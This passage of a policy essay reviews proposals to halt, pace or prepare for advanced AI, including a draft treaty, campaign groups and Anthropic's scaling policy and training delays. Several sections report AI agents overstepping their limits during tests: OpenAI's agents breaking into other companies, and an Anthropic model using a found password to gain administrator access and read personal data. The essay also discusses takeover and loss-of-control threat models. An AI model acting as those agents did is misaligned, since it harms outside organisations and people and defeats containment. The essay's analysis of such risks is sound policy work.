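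Limits on chips would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after three years one chip could do what 27 did at the start, which is more than the treaty's limit of 16. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, which may be practical because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

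A country that suspected cheating could request an inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. If one did, the other would have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

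Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including a country that never joined. The attacking member would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft cites the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

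A country could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms might bind a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply.

### Cheating, intrusion and how a halt would end

Nearly everyone on both sides agrees that one laboratory or country would achieve little by pausing alone. According to a 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that did so would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

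Critics expect a rival to sign the treaty and cheat. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s is a fair test of this objection, because Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could find one that size. At the same speed as before, it would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days and reach about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year. That would be a serious breach, but only about six times the computation OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. The cheater would probably get a model similar to one that already exists, unless secret research had made training much more efficient. The treaty could therefore work despite some hidden chips, but not despite much hidden research, some of which a few people with ordinary computers could do unnoticed.

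As in the stag hunt, the better protection against cheating would be leaders' fear of superintelligence, even if their own side built it. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet. They propose starting with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, which would be useful even to governments that never went further.

The treaty would also be intrusive. Foreign inspectors would work inside data centres, and governments would monitor scientists who had committed no crime. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who would let the race continue, but it is less convincing against people who want milder rules, because they can worry about both dangers. Military strikes are even harder to defend.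 A government that attacked a nuclear-armed country over a data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

Ending a halt could be as difficult as starting one. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on what works, but it leaves the details open. Changes need the council's unanimous approval, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place for its own reasons. The halt could also end too suddenly. If one side left, the other might rush to restart development, perhaps with chips it had accumulated during the halt. For that reason, the draft lets the council limit global chip production.

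### Campaigners and bills

The groups that campaign for a halt differ in their aims and methods. PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to make them safe, and its volunteers hold lawful protests and lobby politicians. StopAI, a smaller group in California, wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI wants to prohibit only superintelligence and focuses on persuading legislators.

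In March 2026 PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the Future of Life Institute, trade unions and religious groups. It calls for a halt to the race for superintelligence, on the same two conditions as the 2025 statement, and for measures that are easier for most people to support, such as labels on AI-generated material.

Campaigners found more sympathetic politicians in September. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and warned that developers of superintelligence think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti, the head of ControlAI, describes legislators' efforts around that time in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, with support from several parties, to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek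 an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims, and ControlAI showed its own draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Bills from individual British MPs seldom become law without the government's help, and Sanders and Casar's legislation would need the usual 60 votes in the Senate.

ControlAI's bill would ban only superintelligence, which makes it easier to support than MIRI's treaty but would also make it harder to apply. Regulators would have to predict, before training, whether a model would be superintelligent. MIRI's team set their limit so low because they think nobody can make that prediction.

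Miotti also says that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". That is true only if safety research achieves nothing in the added time. Other campaigners are willing to work with people who favour pacing. When world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations in September, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and doesn't mention a halt.

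### What the public wants

Surveys find plenty of support for caution, but the wording matters. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who would accept superintelligence once it met those conditions with people who never would, so someone who expects the proof within two years could be counted with a supporter of StopAI. The word "proven" may also have raised the figure, since few people would say they want a dangerous technology before it is shown to be safe.

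The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which Americans preferred human control to fast development by eight to one, but it gives neither the sample nor the exact question. Such a question makes people choose between control and speed, and accelerationists deny that they have to. Two-thirds of voters in the November exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good, but that question was about AI in general, and many of them may have been thinking of jobs or data centres. None of these questions covered what a halt would require. Someone who wants superintelligence stopped until it is safe might still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or to waiting decades for a cure.

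## The case for preparing: three programmes

Some people would rather prepare society for powerful AI than try to control how fast companies build it, but they disagree about what they are preparing for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, slowly enough for ordinary policymaking to keep up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a century's worth of new technology in about ten years, with very little time to make policy. Vitalik Buterin's programme depends less on timing than on whether inventors can make defence easier than attack.

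### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they argue that better AI methods change little until somebody turns them into products and organisations rearrange their work around those products. Electricity had barely raised measured productivity nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

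Safety further limits how fast AI can learn dangerous tasks. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because their developers couldn't let them crash millions of times.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust statistics about how many people have tried AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. Those figures are old, and revenue has since grown very quickly. But in autumn 2026 the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell worldwide, was about $130 billion, less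 than 0.5% of American GDP. That is consistent with either slow diffusion or an early stage of fast growth.

### Capability without power

The safety half of the argument rests on a distinction between capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change its surroundings). People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough system will get power, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep power away from it. They suggest regular audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving a system only the access its task requires.

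They expect this to work because they think AI will rarely do much better than people who use AI themselves. Chess is an exception, since fast calculation decides the game. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. (Talking someone into a donation is a poor test of the second prediction, they say, because people often give to charity anyway.)

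A company in a race might still give its agents too much access. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poor control is bad for business, and they point to self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber, whose safety culture was lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that the market did not reward caution in social media. When a car hits someone, it is clear which company is involved, but researchers still argue about what harm recommendation algorithms have done. So competition rewards care only where people can trace the harm to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which limits how far it applies to a race between states.

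### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Resilience means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whoever causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and they defended it at length in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

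Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no physical bottleneck like that for AI. The main techniques are public, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce for longer would have to control more and more of what people publish and build. If the controls failed, perhaps because someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on them would have no other defence.

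MIRI's draft treaty treats specialised chips as the bottleneck, but it also has to restrict research into better algorithms, the kind of escalation Narayanan and Kapoor predict. They more or less agree with MIRI's team about how intrusive a lasting ban would have to be, but disagree about whether the danger justifies it.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security to argue for resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies instead paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and automated their testing. Some tools for finding flaws have been far better than any unaided person for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited most, because they can examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders can.

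The two strategies can undermine each other. Spreading AI widely prevents any one company or government from dominating but makes a dangerous system harder to contain, and concentrating it does the reverse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* shows that people's worries depend heavily on what they expect AI to become. People who see AI as a normal technology worry mainly about uneven adoption, unreliable systems and more people gaining dangerous abilities, while those who expect it to become an autonomous power worry about concentrated power and loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between these views would work, though they think some measures, such as transparency, help whichever view is right.

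### What 2026 did to the argument

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its readership, but the year's events are a better test of its argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so more capable models don't by themselves refute their view. They had already said in their newsletter that a breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical of it, just as a disappointing model shouldn't make them less sceptical.

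The July break-in is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies during a test, before any customer had adopted them. One could call a test with a route to the internet a kind of deployment, but then slow adoption gives no protection against it. The incident does support their recommendation of better containment, because it was a containment failure.

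They also conceded in a 2025 footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, which they thought was nowhere close. By November 2026 the head of Google DeepMind was saying that recursive self-improvement had helped speed up his company's work. Their defence is that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. That is plausible for hospitals and courts, but much less so for software, where many of the obstacles are other programs.

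Their essay of May 2026 came before the break-in and deals mainly with misuse. In it they accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt anything, so their case for safety depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, rather than on slow diffusion.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants inventors to improve that balance deliberately. He published his essay *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023, according to the cryptocurrency wallet maker imToken. He called his programme d/acc, a variation on e/acc. In an update, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) described it as decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration.

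The word "differential" refers to differential technological development, an idea Bostrom proposed in 2002. Even if nobody can stop a technology for good, people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, the world is safer if the ability to make a new vaccine in weeks arrives before amateurs can design viruses, even if both technologies arrive eventually. Bostrom would therefore slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin mostly emphasises speeding up protection, and he prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority. This gives him an answer to the accelerationists' fear that safety rules will produce a tyranny.

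The organisers of *d/acc Discovery Day*, a meeting at an Ethereum conference, listed pandemic prevention, security technology and "public epistemics" (tools that help people work out together what is true) among its themes. Concrete examples include:

- Biosecurity: ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, stockpiles of good masks, systems that detect new diseases early, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. These work against natural diseases too.
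- Cybersecurity: programs that feed unusual inputs into software until it breaks, so that its owner can fix the flaw. Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software this way, and they have found additional potential security problems.
- Information: the Community Notes system on the social network X, in which users add context to misleading posts. In a separate experiment, short conversations with the AI model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months.

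Buterin doubts that the profit motive will produce enough investment in defence, because people can benefit from it without paying for it. A lamp that cleans the air in a railway station, for example, protects thousands of passengers who didn't buy it.

It is also hard to tell defence from attack. Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of fixing it, and an AI that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can probably talk them into one. Missile defence is a clearer case, because a country with a perfect system could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Buterin himself is wary of military work. He admires how cheaply Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but warns that weapons built for one war may later be used for a very different cause.

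Buterin has two further proposals in case defences aren't enough, according to ChainCatcher (2025), a cryptocurrency news site. He would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He would also prepare a "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. The stock of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 90% cut would undo almost three years of growth, and a 99% cut about five and a half. Better algorithms would offset some of the loss. Manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into chips before the emergency, and whoever controlled it would have the kind of central power that Buterin wants to avoid.

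### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Moorhouse think society may have far less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) they start from a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

*S* is the world's research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The first exponent is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The second is there because people find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort.

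In the long run, technology in this model grows at 0.75/2.4, or about 31%, of the rate at which research effort grows. Effort has been growing by about 4% a year, so technology grows by about 1.25% a year. To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year. After ten years, it would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620, times its original level.

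No plausible increase in human researchers could achieve that, but AI might. Each year, the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen to about a tenth, and the computing power for running models has grown about 2.5-fold. Once AI could match human researchers, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that companies can't scale up training any further and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Research effort then grows only fivefold a year, which is still about ten-million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment, but the scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000.

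This apparently enormous margin depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different equation, in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for results. A ten-million-fold increase then produces growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% or so needed for a tenfold acceleration. They admit that the case is then no longer clear, especially since this equation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that much of the world works this way. Nobody learns whether a drug or an economic policy is safe without trying it on people, and societies won't allow those trials to multiply a thousandfold.

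MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few experiments, and that a century's progress overall doesn't require a century's progress in medicine. That is fair, but it also means the accelerated decade could bring new cyberweapons well before many cures.

### Which preparations can't wait

If technology speeds up tenfold, people and institutions won't keep pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

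MacAskill and Moorhouse list the challenges that such a decade would bring, including AI takeover, new weapons, small groups seizing power, regimes that use AI to make their values permanent, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and competition that rewards recklessness. They also list mass persuasion by AI, the fair sharing of new wealth, and challenges nobody has foreseen yet.

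An obvious objection is that an aligned superintelligence could solve these problems better than people can now, while a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. But they give several reasons for starting early on the rest:

| Why it can't wait | Example | What to do now |
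|---|---|---|
| The danger comes before AI good enough to help | A few people use AI to take over a government | Spread data centres and access to leading models among many democratic countries |
| Early decisions set precedents | Rules on autonomous weapons and outer space | Negotiate the rules while they are still open |
| Institutions change slowly | Officials who may not use the best models | Change the procurement rules and train staff |
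| Agreement is easier before anyone has won | The United States and China both fear losing | Agree in advance to share power and benefits |

The last row bears directly on the race. A country that expects a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first part of an enormous fortune is worth far more than the last. A deal to share the gains lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The deal has to come early, since a country that has already won has no reason to share. It also has to be credible, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very difficult.

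They also want to slow the most dangerous period. One suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner, so that it unfolds over more years and never goes as fast. Like Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, this works only if something makes competitors hold back in the later stages.

### Defences that arrive late

Some of this preparation has begun. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to an advanced model so that they can find and fix flaws in their software, and OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor call both "important but insufficient on their own", and cite no sums or results for either. EF, an investor in new companies, has set up a programme for founders of defensive start-ups, and 80,000 Hours promoted it alongside an interview with Buterin. Researchers are also improving how they measure the problem.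 The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to write a paper that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy.

Government has done less. Narayanan and Kapoor found a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, but no concrete federal action, even on measures both sides of the debate support. They blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Restricting a few AI companies may take only a presidential order, while protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and years of work by many agencies.

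This is the weakest point in their programme, because their own account of slow adoption applies to defences too. A hospital that needs five years to adopt a new records system won't install automated security in weeks, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition won't be smooth by default. In the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up. Although Narayanan and Kapoor are more relaxed than most about the speed of AI research, they think testing models before release could give defenders some extra time, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

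The delays would matter more if MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is right. When Pfizer and BioNTech announced the final trial results of their Covid-19 vaccine, a key American regulatory meeting was still almost a month away, perhaps partly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice. If the world moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would do as much harm as a ten-month delay does now. Defence may also stay more expensive than attack in some fields, however early people start. For example, building a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than protecting against one.

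Loss of control is a harder problem still. Masks and software updates protect people from an attacker of roughly human ability, but MIRI's team expects a superintelligence to find a way around any defence that people can build. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a misaligned system would have to get power by the same routes as a human attacker, so the same defences would stop it. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further observations settled the matter. But astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas part of the evidence about advanced AI comes from building it.

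Buterin's soft pause is meant for use if defences fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the problem of AI takeover largely to other researchers, though they think it deserves much more attention than it gets. Even if they are right, preparation is useful because most disasters would fall short of a takeover. RAND (2026), an American research institute, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit is left after subtracting the damage.

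A laboratory can also use the case for defence to justify moving faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders need powerful AI, and that restricting it would leave them unprotected while determined attackers trained their own. This is a good reason to give hospitals and software companies early access to an existing model, but not to build the next one sooner. By their own estimate, attackers would have something similar to the new model within months, when hospitals would still be installing defences against the previous one.

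## Anthropic: competing in order to set the standard

Anthropic's founders feared powerful AI but decided to build it anyway. They expected several organisations to develop it regardless, so they wanted the leaders to include careful people whose example could change how the others behaved. Amodei says the aim was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

That is a demanding standard, because a new competitor also makes the race more crowded. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public capabilities, maximum enmity and μ at 1, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%. Anthropic's example has to do enough good to outweigh whatever risk its entry added. People can observe whether rivals copied its practices and whether the company kept to them once they hurt its business, though nobody can observe how the race would have gone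 without Anthropic.

### How one company is supposed to pull up the rest

Amodei calls the process a race to the top. He means showing that a responsible practice is workable, so that rivals lose something if they don't adopt it, rather than rushing to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can use.

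A race to the top would make some precautions less of a disadvantage than they are in the 2013 model, because a practice that attracts engineers or customers offsets part of that disadvantage. But engineers and customers can reward only the precautions they know about. They can read a published policy, while hardly anyone outside a company would know if it had spent three weeks on a test instead of six.

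Recruits' explanations may also mislead. Mowshowitz worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite its practices whether or not they cared about them, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. (He thinks the effects are usually good all the same.)

Rivals have clearly copied some of Anthropic's safety commitments. Anthropic published a policy for handling dangerous models in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Embedded evaluators are a clearer example. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors employee-like access, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz praises both companies but says that neither is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because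 both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, its lead also accelerates the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works when the company isn't in the lead, but less powerfully.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Under its terms, Anthropic would pause if it became able to train a more dangerous model before it could meet the requirements for that model's level. In May 2025 the company applied the third level's safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had established whether the model needed them.

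Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

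This repeats the founding argument, which makes sense if rivals won't stop. But it removes the promise when competition is most likely to make a company careless. In the 2013 model, a leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows, and Anthropic had now written something close to that into its own rules. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have had a lead large enough to oblige it to pause.

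Risk reports partly replaced the promise, and Mowshowitz finds those from Anthropic and OpenAI enlightening and often embarrassing for the companies. But he doubts that any law could require such reports in a way companies couldn't game. Anthropic has already written a framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, separate from its own policy. He takes this as a sign that the company would submit one document for the law and another "for real".

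Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, even as it loosened its written policy. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic. In April Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public, but an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement. Still, holding back a finished model is better evidence of restraint than a written policy, because it delays sales.

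Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed accidents. In cybersecurity tests, an outside partner had left models connected to the internet, and four of them reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). An early version of one model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and read somebody's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight or had coordinated with one another. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier forms of training by reward. The pauses show that Anthropic will stop some work after an accident, which is less than it promised in 2023,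 when it said it would stop before one.

Staff can also punish a company by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning that superintelligence might kill everyone, and NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested. That suggests he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Rivals' recruiters could also learn from his resignation, though Amodei would not want them to, that a reputation for safety can drive staff away when they think the company doesn't live up to it.

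### From mandatory tests to a speed limit

Amodei's demands on government grew quickly during 2026. In June he asked for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Even then, he worried that the measures policymakers were considering were at least a year behind the technology.

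In September Amodei called for slower progress and gave two reasons for the change. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

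He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

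Anthropic committed only to the first. Its share prospectus, filed in October, seemed to confirm that it would go no further alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that, apart from the evaluators, the company thought pacing worthwhile only if the whole industry took part.

In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to slow frontier development. The last would let authorities block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. States could pass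 stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Amodei also announced what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. It had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are so close together. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. With staff moved to security, it found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters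 report. (That number means little without knowing how many of the problems were serious.)

During a delay to pretraining, Anthropic can go on improving models it has already pretrained, and customers may barely notice. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The effect should appear later, when Anthropic's next newly pretrained model arrives after its rivals' models instead of before them.

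### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Anthropic's newest measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

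Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the one before it, and would need 90 days to produce the next. The older model can keep working during the wait, so a company loses only half of the waiting time:

| Wait | Time until the next model |
|---|---|
| None | 90 days |
| 14 days | 97 days |
| 60 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 135 days |

At that pace, Anthropic's own rule delays the next model by a week, but the rule would matter more if research sped up. If the new model needed only 10 days to produce its successor, a 14-day wait would lengthen that to 17. However fast the models became, none could help build the next until it was 14 days old, so there could be at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 90-day wait four. The rule therefore slows ordinary progress only a little but would slow a runaway loop much more, which is presumably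 why Amodei likes the comparison to a control rod.

The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successor. In *AI 2027*, the disaster becomes hard to prevent once a misaligned model designs the next one. Fourteen days is probably too short to catch such a model. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic in the autumn, according to Tech Trenches' dates. It was studying the company's pace of research rather than testing a single model, but a search for hidden goals may well take months too.

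METR's review is also the best outside evidence that the loop has begun. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. But most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. METR also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The Tech Trenches post adds that better scores on well-specified tasks didn't always make the product better. Its writer, who uses Claude for programming, avoided the newest model for most of the year.

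The exemptions may matter more than the number of days. Anthropic can use a new model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. That is sensible, since delaying safety research too would waste part of the time gained. But the two kinds of research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, and it also makes the model a better research assistant. Anthropic decides how to classify each project. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches complains that he doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days or logs what the new model worked on. A law would also have to define when a model "advances the frontier", or a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

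Anthropic's wait is also much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everybody. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says that the wait is an experiment, that it may grow, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He can consistently accept 14 days alone and 90 days if everyone else waits too, since a company that waits alone loses ground. But Anthropic set out to show that competition and caution can go together, and if Reuters is right, competition has cut one of its precautions to less than a quarter of what Amodei considers appropriate.

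### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original training schedule, so outsiders can't confirm that the date moved, and that Anthropic itself decides when its preparations are good enough to start. The blogger still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

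The prospectus was public on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The prospectus gave no dates and didn't name the model, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) points out, so this may not have been the delay in the essay. It probably was, since both delays concern the start of pretraining and are of similar length. If so, the delay in the 30 November headlines had already been disclosed in October.

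The reason for the delay had also changed a little, from theft in the prospectus to both security and alignment in the essay. Any company with valuable secrets wants to keep thieves out, so a delay for that purpose is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay to make the model safer. Amodei could reply that theft is a safety problem too, because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Embedded evaluators could settle some of this by comparing the company's internal plans with its public statements.

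### Fear, launches and share sales

Tech Trenches also objects to the timing. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and three days later its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an article on AI that builds itself. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the second essay on pacing was published, 11 days after trading began.

None of this shows that the warnings are a sales technique. Anthropic releases models every few weeks, so almost anything it publishes will be close to a launch, and the blogger admits he can't prove anyone chose the dates. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because the index company MSCI was adding them to its indexes. The essay can't have helped to sell the original shares, because Anthropic's $81 billion offering was already complete. The price does suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to cost them much.

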